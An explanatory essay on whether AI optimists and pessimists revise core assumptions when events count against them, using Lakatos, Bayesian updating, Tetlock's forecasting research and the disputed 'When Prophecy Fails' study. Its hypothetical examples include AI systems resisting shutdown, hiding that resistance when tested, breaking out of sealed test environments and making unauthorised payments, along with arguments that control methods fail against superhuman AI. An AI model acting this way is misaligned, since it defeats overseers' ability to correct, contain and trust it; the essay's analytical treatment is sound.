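# Do the core assumptions in AI debates change when events count against them?

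## What do AI optimists and pessimists assume, and what would count as a change?

The debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about how powerful AI systems will become, how fast, and whether people will still be able to direct them afterwards. AI optimists expect advanced AI to stay controllable and to do far more good than harm. AI pessimists think advanced AI is likely enough to cause a catastrophe that the world should slow, stop or tightly control its development. Many of them mean an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Both camps argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that does nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, though definitions differ.

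Capability sceptics, a separate group, doubt that present methods, chiefly the training of ever larger language models, will ever lead to very powerful AI. People often mistake them for optimists because they dismiss talk of extinction, but someone can think superintelligence is a fantasy and also think that chatbots do more harm than good. People can also think extinction unlikely without doubting that AI will become very powerful. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90% but differed widely on the danger.

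Two texts from April 2025 have come to stand for the wider dispute. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. Readers tend to see the second as sceptical, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect profound effects, and that their expectations for labour are at the more aggressive end of what economists in the field predict. They are close to the optimists in thinking that people can keep AI under control, and they give some of the clearest statements of optimist premises. But they would not call themselves optimists, because they do not promise that the good will outweigh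 the harm, and they think the benefits will take hard work and painful choices.

### Core and supporting assumptions

A core assumption is a premise that most of a camp's other conclusions depend on and that its members seldom test. A supporting assumption links the core assumption to a prediction, and people can drop it without giving up the core. Suppose an optimist believes that people will keep control of AI. She also believes that developers' monitoring will catch bad behaviour early, so she predicts a year without serious incidents. If a serious incident occurs, she can decide that the monitoring was poor and that better monitoring will work, and still believe that people will keep control.

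The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) described scientists in much these terms. His "Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" was, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science. Popper wanted scientists to try to show that their own guiding ideas were false. In the summary of Lakatos in Godfrey-Smith's lecture slides (2020), people working within a research programme modify their theories when something goes wrong, rather than immediately rejecting the programme's basic ideas. These basic ideas form a "hard core", surrounded by a "protective belt" of less fundamental ideas that apply the core to the world. Any version of the theory that an experiment can test contains some of each. On the strict reading in PhilPapers' *Research Programs*, the hard core cannot be modified,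 and a change in the belt only begins a new phase of the same programme.

For an AI pessimist, the hard core might include the claim that being very capable does not by itself give an AI good goals. The belt might include the claim that larger language models are the route to such an AI. If language models stop improving, the pessimist can expect the danger to come from some other method and remain a pessimist.

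Lakatos had science in mind. Quarrels over AI are also quarrels over what governments should do, and for those the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the Advocacy Coalition Framework. In the version that Sabatier and Weible, in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, set out, most policymaking takes place among specialists in a particular field, whose behaviour the wider political and economic system also affects. These specialists have limited time and attention. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain that they simplify the world through a hierarchy of beliefs, which they then use to filter and interpret whatever reaches them. It has three levels:

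| Level | What it contains | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Basic convictions about values and human nature | Human societies generally learn to live with what they invent |
| Policy core | Basic strategies and positions within one policy field | Developers should build advanced AI and correct its faults as they go |
| Secondary | Instrumental decisions that put the policy core into practice | A safety report is due once a model's training passes a set amount of computing |

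In *deep core beliefs*, Hudson quotes the political scientist Paul Cairney, who compares a change in deep core beliefs to a religious conversion and says they are too broad to guide detailed policy.

The hard core and the deep core are easily confused but different. The belief that people will keep control of AI belongs to the hard core of the optimists' account because so much else depends on it. In Sabatier's scheme, it ranks below the deep core, at about the level of the policy core, because it is a belief about one technology and not about human nature. A person could therefore give it up without anything like a conversion. Beliefs about AI may also be less rigid because AI policy is a young field. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) suggest that when an issue is new, the policy beliefs of those involved are probably not yet well established. Some apparent changes of mind about AI policy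 may be people making up their minds for the first time.

### What optimists take for granted

The optimists' most basic premise is that AI remains a tool with no ends of its own, and that the harm it does comes from its users or from bad engineering. In a passage from their original essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor fault both utopian and dystopian visions of AI for "a common tendency to treat it akin to a separate species". The AI researcher Yann LeCun defended the premise on the Lex Fridman podcast. He argued that the wish to dominate is wired into social species, and that engineers have no good reason to build it into a machine and every reason to build in obedience.

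Optimists also assume that real-world bottlenecks slow AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a new capability from any effect on society. Developers have to turn the capability into a product, users have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to change around it. Each step has its own speed limit. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of not modernising. The original essay compares AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours, with driverless cars, which needed more than two decades because every round of learning on real roads had to be safe.

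The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that the essay it criticizes looks only at the most cautious. It adds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades reflect how much data present systems need, and that need can shrink. Its strongest point is that AI companies face little regulation, are expert users, and have little to stop them from using a new model for AI research at once. The bottleneck argument is strong for hospitals and courts but much weaker for AI companies, where the pessimists expect the trouble to start.

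People disagree even about how fast AI is being adopted now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that each side seems to grow more certain as evidence accumulates.

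A third premise is that society has time to adapt if effects come slowly. Adapting does not require foresight. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted did not happen. They want institutions that can cope with surprises. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, which makes it hard to judge. If institutions fail to adapt, one may conclude either that the premise was false or that nobody followed the advice.

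The last premise is that people can fix faults as they appear. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, saying that engineers never found a general principle of jet safety but refined the design over decades, and that better engines turned out to be safer. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise control from outside the AI. They think people can control AI without solving alignment (training an AI so that its behaviour fits human values and expectations), and they say such control does not even seem particularly hard. Their model is the defence against fraudulent email. Nobody can build a word processor that stops people writing lies, so the defence relies on filters, browser warnings and trained staff.

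Some claims in this camp look like core assumptions but are not. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because, they argue, people already perform close to the limit that chance imposes. The AI Futures Project answers that someone more talented or better equipped has passed every supposed limit of human talent, and it sees no reason why the current record should be the last. An AI that beat the best teams would refute the prediction and the assumption about human limits behind it, but not the argument about bottlenecks.

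### What pessimists take for granted

Pessimists assume that being capable does not give an AI good goals, so it could plan very well and care nothing for people. Several of Fridman's guests deny this because they think a mind able to destroy the world would also be able to weigh competing aims and reason about ethics. A pessimist can accept this and reply that understanding ethics does not make a system act on it.

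The next premise is that many different goals favour seeking power. Whatever a system's goal, it will usually do better with more resources and will fail if somebody switches it off, so it could resist its makers without hating anyone. Most of the pessimists' case rests on this premise and the previous one. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting danger "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where further observation is unlikely to do so.

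The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction doesn't hold. It points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It also recalls early March 2020, when cautious people declined to plan for a pandemic because the forecast still rested on unproven assumptions. The reply seems right about nuclear war. But pessimists should welcome Narayanan and Kapoor's underlying point. If research can show whether AI systems develop dangerous goals, then evidence could refute the premise that they do.

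Another premise is that control methods fail as AI becomes more capable than its makers. The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI is near the human level, and in the project's own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive by buying time. But the project expects control to fail later, comparing the problem to espionage. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have modest means and that one's own software can be trusted. An intelligence agency can assume neither, so it spends much of its effort making sure that its own agents are not working for the enemy.

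Pessimists assume that people may be unable to recover from the first serious failure. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, another of Fridman's guests, compares lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single fault for a century or more. People recover and learn from ordinary security failures, but he thinks they might not get the chance with a superintelligence. This premise explains why pessimists don't accept LeCun's turbojets as a guide. It also makes their position hard to test against ordinary experience, because a long run of small, repairable failures does not show that a large one would be repairable.

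Many pessimists also assume recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years, and describes it as its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. But someone who thinks that control fails once AI is capable enough has reason to worry even if that AI takes fifty years to build. The premise is core to *AI 2027* but only supporting for pessimism in general.

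Narayanan and Kapoor say that recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute, and the two sides disagree about which questions are cruxes. Their guide describes worldviews as tight bundles of assumptions, vocabulary and readings of the evidence that reinforce one another, and they warn that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole bundle. They also say that the guide's economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that readers can accept either set without the other. This is hard to reconcile with a tight bundle, because if the two sets are separable, a person could change half of the worldview and keep the rest.

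### Where the arguments collide

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper by three researchers that first appeared in December 2025, examines which kinds of premise divide people on AI risk. It uses an ensemble of large language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the subject. A 2026 revision extended the material to episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two models each summarise what a guest said about AI, and a third compares the summaries and produces a final one. In the same way, the models turn each final summary into chains of premises leading to a conclusion, and label every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition. They then pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic and check whether one person could hold both. If not, they look for the premises that clash. Finally, they check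 whether each clash would disappear if the speakers resolved another. The clashes that would remain are the roots of the disagreement.

On existential risk this produced 9,182 pairs, of which 7,526 were real disagreements. The fair comparison is between how often a type of premise occurs in the arguments and how often it lies at the root of a dispute:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
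|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

People on opposite sides mostly accept each other's facts and want the same things, but they disagree about causes and predictions. LeCun and Yampolskiy clash at seven points, including three root disagreements: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether we can learn anything from the long history of countermeasures about a failure that allows no second attempt. *Why They Disagree* sums up the dispute over existential risk as one of design against emergence. Optimists see AI as an artefact whose makers can foresee what it will do, while pessimists see it as a complex system whose behaviour goes beyond what its makers can foresee. The argument about jobs is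 similarly about whether technology will again create new work as it destroys old work. Values and definitions seemed to play a larger part only in the debate about AI companions, and that sample was too small to be sure.

The findings need some caution, partly because one host chose all the speakers as guests. People may also keep their values to themselves in a friendly interview, although the models were used to infer unstated premises. The thousands of pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so the same arguments recur, and the researchers widened their margins of error to allow for this. Two doctoral students checked the extraction of arguments and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. The models also did the harder step of locating where two arguments clash, and both worker models matched the final result exactly in only about 60% of cases.

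The sorting also repeats the confusion between sceptics and optimists. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, is that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists, which is scepticism about capabilities. The roboticist Sergey Levine said that today's risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable, and this one statement counts as both optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety of AI systems. The paper also records arguments at one point in time and does not follow anyone through a change of mind. Even so, its main result bears on whether minds could change, because events can, at least in principle, settle a dispute over causes and forecasts but not one over values.

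### What both camps share

Events may not settle the disagreement between the two sides soon. In July 2025 several participants in the debate spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, grew out of that result. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and members of the *AI 2027* team revised it with Narayanan and Kapoor until it represented the views of all of them.

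Their eleven points of agreement depend on the idea of strong AGI, which they define as AI systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides say that before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology: it will work mostly as a tool, it will not operate on its own for long periods, and whenever it automates one part of a job, another part will become the bottleneck. They also agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. They say AI systems may well beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of ability) by 2027 or 2028, but those systems may still fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team, whose median dates fell between 2030 and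 2035, only barely agreed.

They also share more of the pessimists' worries than the public debate suggests. Both sides think that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current trajectory, AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They therefore agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from autonomous control of critical systems. They also agree that developers should be open about their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and that governments should build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing. Both sides think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

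The two sides disagree first about strong AGI. The *AI 2027* team sees current systems as early steps toward it and thinks it will more likely than not arrive within the decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that anyone will develop it in a laboratory by enlarging language models. They see it as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and think reaching it will require feedback from the real world, at the pace the real world allows. They also expect outside safeguards to help control what AI does, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman and therefore considers alignment essential.

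Most events short of strong AGI therefore fit both pictures. Neither a record benchmark score nor an embarrassing failure surprises either side. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Strong AGI by a slower route might still fit their framework. Asterisk's joint essay gives no comparable condition under which the *AI 2027* team would be wrong. Events could also count against the views both sides share, for example if systems well short of strong AGI began to act on their own for long stretches.

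Other critics think this whole way of arguing overestimates AI. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain of sweeping visions in which AGI dissolves human institutions like an alchemist's solvent. Their example is the investor Marc Andreessen, an optimist, but the complaint also applies to any pessimist who expects AGI to do harm by dissolving institutions. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly calls the belief that AI is unprecedented and AGI imminent a "map" that has guided investment and government policy and may be wrong. A later reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the calmer view is popular because people wish it were true.

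Pointing out the other side's assumptions doesn't settle the debate for either side. The claim that institutions and physical limits will keep AI to a familiar scale is also an assumption, and people who hold it can be as reluctant to give it up as anyone. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged. Narayanan and Kapoor told their new readers that they had misunderstood the thesis. It predicts slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept it. This position is consistent, but it rules out most news about AI capabilities as evidence for or against the thesis. The main evidence left is how quickly AI changes work, research and institutions.

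### Five things a change of position can be

Observers tend to describe a shift in someone's position after an event too coarsely, saying either that she changed her mind or that she refused to. The optimist discussed earlier, for example, thinks that people will keep control of AI, partly because developers test new systems in sealed environments. She then learns that a system has broken out of one.

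1. She may give up the core assumption. She now thinks that people will probably lose control of advanced AI, and the conclusions that rested on the old belief shift with it, including her views on how fast companies should go and who should have access to the strongest systems. If none of those other views moves, it is doubtful that the core has.

2. She may hold the assumption less confidently, say at 80% where she used to be at 95%. She is still an optimist and may sound the same as before, so outsiders easily miss this. It is a real update, that is, a change in how probable she thinks a claim is after new evidence or argument. But somebody who never stated a probability can claim to have made such an update at no cost.

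3. She may replace a supporting assumption. Sealed environments turn out to leak, so she puts her trust in AI systems that watch other AI systems. Her confidence in human control is unchanged. There is nothing dishonest in this, and she may be right about the new safeguard.

4. She may move a date. She had expected dependable control methods by 2027 and now says 2030. Pessimists do the same when a year of predicted danger passes quietly. A new date sometimes follows from a revised belief about the speed of progress, in which case a supporting assumption has changed too. At other times the date is all that changes.

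5. She may change only what she says in public. Suppose she runs an AI company. After the break-out she begins to speak of grave risks, because regulators and customers expect it, and privately believes what she believed before. The reverse also happens: an executive loses faith in the safeguards and keeps to the old script while the company is raising money. Her speeches will not distinguish these cases from a real change of mind. What she spends on safeguards, and which products she holds back at a loss, may.

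## Why can an assumption survive events that seem to refute it?

A forecast about AI depends on supporting assumptions as well as a core one, so a failed forecast does not show which assumption was false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem described it in 1906 for experiments in physics, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it in 1951 to human knowledge in general.

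### What a failed prediction leaves open

Suppose an optimist predicts that a bank can let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, make payments for a year without an unauthorised transfer. Her core assumption is that people will keep control of AI. She also assumes that the bank has switched on the developer's safeguards, that the safeguards cover payments, and that the agent will behave at work as it did in testing. During the year, the agent sends money to an account that nobody approved. If the four premises together rule out such a transfer, at least one of them is false, but the transfer alone doesn't show which. She can conclude that people are losing control of AI, or she can keep her core assumption and conclude that the bank failed to switch on a safeguard.

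A pessimist is in the same position when a danger fails to appear. He holds that most goals give a system a reason to keep running, and he predicts that more capable models will resist shutdown more often. He also has to assume that the models have lasting goals, that they notice the shutdown coming, and that a test would reveal their resistance. If researchers run the test and find no increase, most goals may give a system less reason to keep running than he thought. But today's models may also have no lasting goals, or they may have recognised the test and complied.

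Some of these explanations are easier to check than others. The bank's records will show whether its safeguards were on, but it is much harder to establish whether a model hid its resistance. If the pessimist would have taken resistance as proof of danger, and takes its absence as proof of concealment, no result could have counted against his view. The optimist can protect his view in the same way by saying after every incident that the wrong safeguards were used, without ever saying beforehand which ones are right.

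Probability gives some guidance about which belief to blame. Suppose the optimist began the year 95% sure that people will keep control and 60% sure that the bank's safeguards were in order, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that the transfer could not have happened if both were true, and was equally likely in every other case. After the transfer, her confidence in the safeguards should fall from 60% to 7%, but her confidence in human control should fall only from 95% to 88%. If a colleague started with the two figures swapped, his confidence in human control should fall from 60% to 7%. Core assumptions survive partly because people were surer of them to begin with, and the calculation doesn't test whether that initial confidence was justified.

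### One piece of evidence, two readers

People who start from different probabilities can also respond correctly to the same evidence and end up looking further apart. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is easiest to follow in odds. It multiplies the odds a person gave a claim before the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

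Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%, which are odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. Both then see an event that they consider five times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by five. The optimist's odds become 5 to 832, or about 0.6%, and the pessimist's become 5 to 4, or about 56%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 55, even though neither has ignored the evidence or overreacted to it.

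The gap stays the same when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the evidence adds about 1.6 to everybody's figure. The optimist moves from −6.7 to −5.1 and the pessimist from −1.4 to 0.2, so they remain about 5.3 apart. This means the pessimist's odds are 208 times the optimist's both before and after the event.

More evidence of the same strength, each piece independent of the last, eventually brings the percentages together:

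| Pieces of evidence | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 56% | 55 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 86% | 83 |
| 3 | 13% | 97% | 84 |
| 4 | 43% | 99.4% | 56 |
| 5 | 79% | 99.9% | 21 |

Someone who stopped watching after the third piece of evidence would conclude that evidence makes these two people disagree more. Real events are also seldom independent. Five incidents caused by the same faulty software provide little more evidence than one, so a very low initial estimate can stay low even after many incidents.

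This assumes that the two agree about how likely the evidence was, and often they won't. Imagine that an AI system breaks out of a sealed test environment and its developers catch it within hours. The pessimist thinks there was a 50% chance of this if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not, so his odds rise fivefold and his probability reaches 56%, as before. The optimist reasons that a truly dangerous system would have waited until nobody could stop it, and that engineers learn from clumsy failures caught early. She puts the chance at 20% if the danger is real and 40% if it is not, so her odds halve and her probability falls from 0.12% to 0.06%. The same event has moved them in opposite directions, and the gap has grown in log-odds too, with his odds now about 2,080 times hers. They disagree about a causal premise, namely how a dangerous AI would behave.

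Her reading is legitimate, but if she counts a caught break-out as good news, she must count a year in which developers catch none as bad news. On her figures, such a year is a third more likely if the danger is real (80% against 60%), so it should make her slightly more worried. If she would have found that year reassuring too, she has broken Bayes' rule. Likewise, a year without a caught break-out should lower the pessimist's estimate. Few people in either camp write down such figures before the event, and afterwards it is easy to choose figures that suit one's view.

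### The defences experts use

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in this kind of reasoning towards the end of the Cold War. He recalls in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that American conservatives in the 1980s thought the Soviet Union would never change but that the West could contain it, while liberals feared that President Reagan was driving it back towards Stalinism. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Yet according to the summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, advisers on the left and the right produced bizarre rationalisations of their wrong predictions. The talk calls this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", a situation in which people get no correction whatever happens.

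Tetlock then collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, Tetlock used Bayes' rule in one chapter to judge whether experts changed their beliefs as much as they should have when events proved them wrong. Many did not, and he listed the reasons they gave. The right-hand column below shows how each reason might sound in an argument about AI.

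| Defence | How it might sound about AI |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast were not met | "I said AI would be safe if companies tested it properly, and this company didn't." |
| Something from outside intervened | "AI would have taken over AI research by now if the chip shortage hadn't got in the way." |
| It almost happened | "The system was one step away from copying itself to another server." |
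| Only the timing was off | "It will happen in 2030 instead of 2027." |
| It was bad luck | "A one-in-a-hundred fault occurred. The odds are still one in a hundred." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn too early than too late." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "AI is too chaotic for anyone's forecast to mean much." |

Any of these defences can be true. The first is the Duhem–Quine problem again, and a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance by 2027 has no reason to be ashamed when it hasn't happened by 2028. The evidence of bias is in how the experts used the defences. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that experts commonly called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none of them said the same about other people's. Forecasters who began confident of their skill sounded by the end like radical sceptics about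 forecasting.

Bad luck cannot explain most of the record either. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened only about 70% of the time. Well-judged forecasts at that confidence would have failed about 10% of the time rather than 30%, so ordinary bad luck accounts for only about a third of the failures.

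The experts most prone to this were those Tetlock calls hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea. Foxes draw on many ideas and put more effort into reconciling those that conflict. Hedgehogs often argued that they had made the right mistake, but Collins notes that foxes still scored better when Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this. A simpler obstacle to learning is that people misremember what they predicted, and those who believe they were right all along don't need a defence.

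These experts on politics may differ from people who argue about AI. But the AI debate shares the features that made the defences so easy to use. Its questions are large, its predicted dates are distant, and many of its predictions depend on what companies or governments do.

### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

A much stronger claim about failed predictions comes from a study of a small group of UFO believers near Chicago. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife who thought that extraterrestrials sent her messages, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. No saucers arrived. In the early hours of the 21st, Martin reported a new message that the world would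 be spared because the group had spread so much light.

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the three psychologists reported that the committed members then believed more firmly, and that people who had avoided publicity began calling newspapers and seeking converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with things they have done. Winning converts would relieve the discomfort, because a belief feels safer when more people share it. If people generally behave this way, hardly any event could dislodge a core assumption about AI.

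Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that Festinger's newly unsealed papers show the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had recruited energetically before the predicted date. Martin's followers wrote to editors, two of their announcements appeared in a magazine, and the researchers' notes from 18 and 19 December describe a good deal of recruiting. The book reported that only eight of the 33 people at the Michigan meetings were heavily committed, but a year later Festinger wrote that the group of 25 to 30 had "believed completely" in the messages.

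The researchers also influenced the events they were observing. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the decisive night he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, she cheered up and wrote the message about the reprieve. He later noted that he had "precipitated" the scene inside the house.

The group broke up afterwards. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the spacemen to collect her in person, and she did not defend the prophecy in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly adds that other researchers mostly did not find the pattern elsewhere. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 showed neither lasting conviction nor new recruiting, a Baha'i group shrank after its predicted date passed, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predictions failed.

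In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Ryan Whalen accepts that Kelly exposed many breaches of ethics but reports that some readers find his argument too narrow to overturn decades of research (quoted in the blog SocraticGadfly, 2025). Kelly concedes that members kept their belief for some days, and he found no record that Martin's chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, ever formally recanted. Some of what he counts as backtracking also looks like reinterpretation. For example, Charles Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which is the kind of explanation Festinger's theory predicts.

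The case can no longer support the claim that refutation makes people believe harder, but it still illustrates the more modest point that a core assumption can survive the failure of a prediction that depended on it. Martin and the Laugheads stopped promoting the prophecy, but they went on believing in extraterrestrials and in psychic messages from them. Kelly says this doesn't vindicate the book, because the book was about the prophecy and such beliefs were common in their circle anyway. That is a fair criticism of Festinger, but the belief that aliens send messages was the core assumption here, and the flood was a dated prediction based on it. One small group, heavily influenced by its observers, cannot show how common this is.

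A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues acted like the group they described in *When Prophecy Fails*. They would have made a bold prediction, seen it fail, distorted the evidence and set about converting the world. The parallel is imperfect because Kelly thinks they knew the truth. If so, they kept making the claim publicly after they had stopped believing it, so their belief did not survive refutation.

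### Peers, employers and money

Shortly before the flood was due, Charles Laughead lost his job as a physician at a university health centre for preaching Martin's message too aggressively. On the night itself he told Riecken that he had cut every tie and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken had prompted this by pretending to waver, but Laughead really had lost his job. People who have staked a career on a belief have more to lose than others by giving it up.

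Peers can also make an assumption harder to give up. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, describe one school of thought on which every group resists unwelcome information because human survival once depended on status, avoiding exclusion and holding the group together. Their project brought together scholars who disagreed about whether conservatives or extremists are more rigid. Of 44 ways of measuring rigidity, the only one they all trusted was how far people move their beliefs towards new evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives and people with extreme views moved their beliefs only very slightly less than others. The studies concerned political claims and did not test the theory about survival, but they give little reason to assume that whoever holds the most extreme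 view of AI must also be the most closed-minded.

Experts also have professional reasons to hold on to their assumptions. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that academic reviewers and funders had long rewarded hedgehogs, and he found it suspicious that two of their defenders showed no interest in helping to design a fairer test. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock, the media also prefer decisive hedgehogs to equivocal foxes. In a 2002 paper quoted by Daily Speculations, the economist Owen Lamont suggested that economic forecasters may have aims other than accuracy, such as wages, credibility, shock value or marketability.

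People in AI debates could have a similar stake in keeping their assumptions. An engineer with shares in an AI company would lose money if she persuaded others that its products were uncontrollable. A campaigner whose donors fear extinction would risk his salary by deciding that extinction was unlikely, and a critic's thousands of subscribers expect to hear that AI is overrated. Such motives do not make anyone wrong, and people tend to notice them mainly in their opponents, much as Tetlock's experts accepted "almost right" as an excuse mainly for their own forecasts.

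Social pressure does not always protect a belief. After the flood failed to come, a popular psychic in Detroit kept one of the undercover observers away from a séance because of the observer's ties to the Laugheads. A camp can drop an embarrassing prediction, and the people associated with it, to protect its reputation. Kelly has also argued that scholars overestimate how often religious groups survive failed prophecies, because groups that dissolve are harder to find and study. Similarly, people who stop believing in an AI camp's core assumption may stop writing about the subject, so the remaining members seem less willing to change their minds than the original group was.

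### When it is reasonable to hold on

People who refuse to give up a core assumption sometimes turn out to be right. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the spot. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, which became known as Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed that it existed. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity that replaced Newton's.

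Le Verrier's two repairs, Neptune and Vulcan, looked equally respectable when he proposed them. Lakatos, the philosopher who introduced the terms "hard core" and "protective belt", judged such repairs by their results. A research programme is progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the repairs only accommodate what people already know. Neptune was a new prediction that astronomers could check, and they found it. Proposing Vulcan was also reasonable, because it gave astronomers something to look for, but holding on to it became less reasonable with every failed search.

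The optimist with the bank can apply this test to her own repair. If the problem was that somebody forgot to switch on the safeguards, banks that do switch them on should see far fewer unauthorised transfers. If they do, she has learned something about safeguards, and some of her continued confidence in human control is justified. If the transfers continue and she gives a new explanation each time, her position is degenerating, even if each explanation is plausible by itself.

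The pessimist's claim that the models hid their resistance can also yield testable predictions. If it is true, models should resist more when they have no sign that anyone is testing them, and researchers who examine a model's internal workings should find traces of the concealment. Confirming either prediction would be impressive, because his opponents do not expect it. But if he can name no observation that would reveal the hiding, the claim only protects his premise.

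Only moving a date, say from 2027 to 2030, does badly on this test because the new forecast makes the same predictions as the old one, just later. The change does better if the forecaster also explains what caused the delay and says what should happen in the meantime. For example, a pessimist might say that AI systems proved worse at long tasks than he expected, and that they will reach a stated level next year if he now has the cause right.

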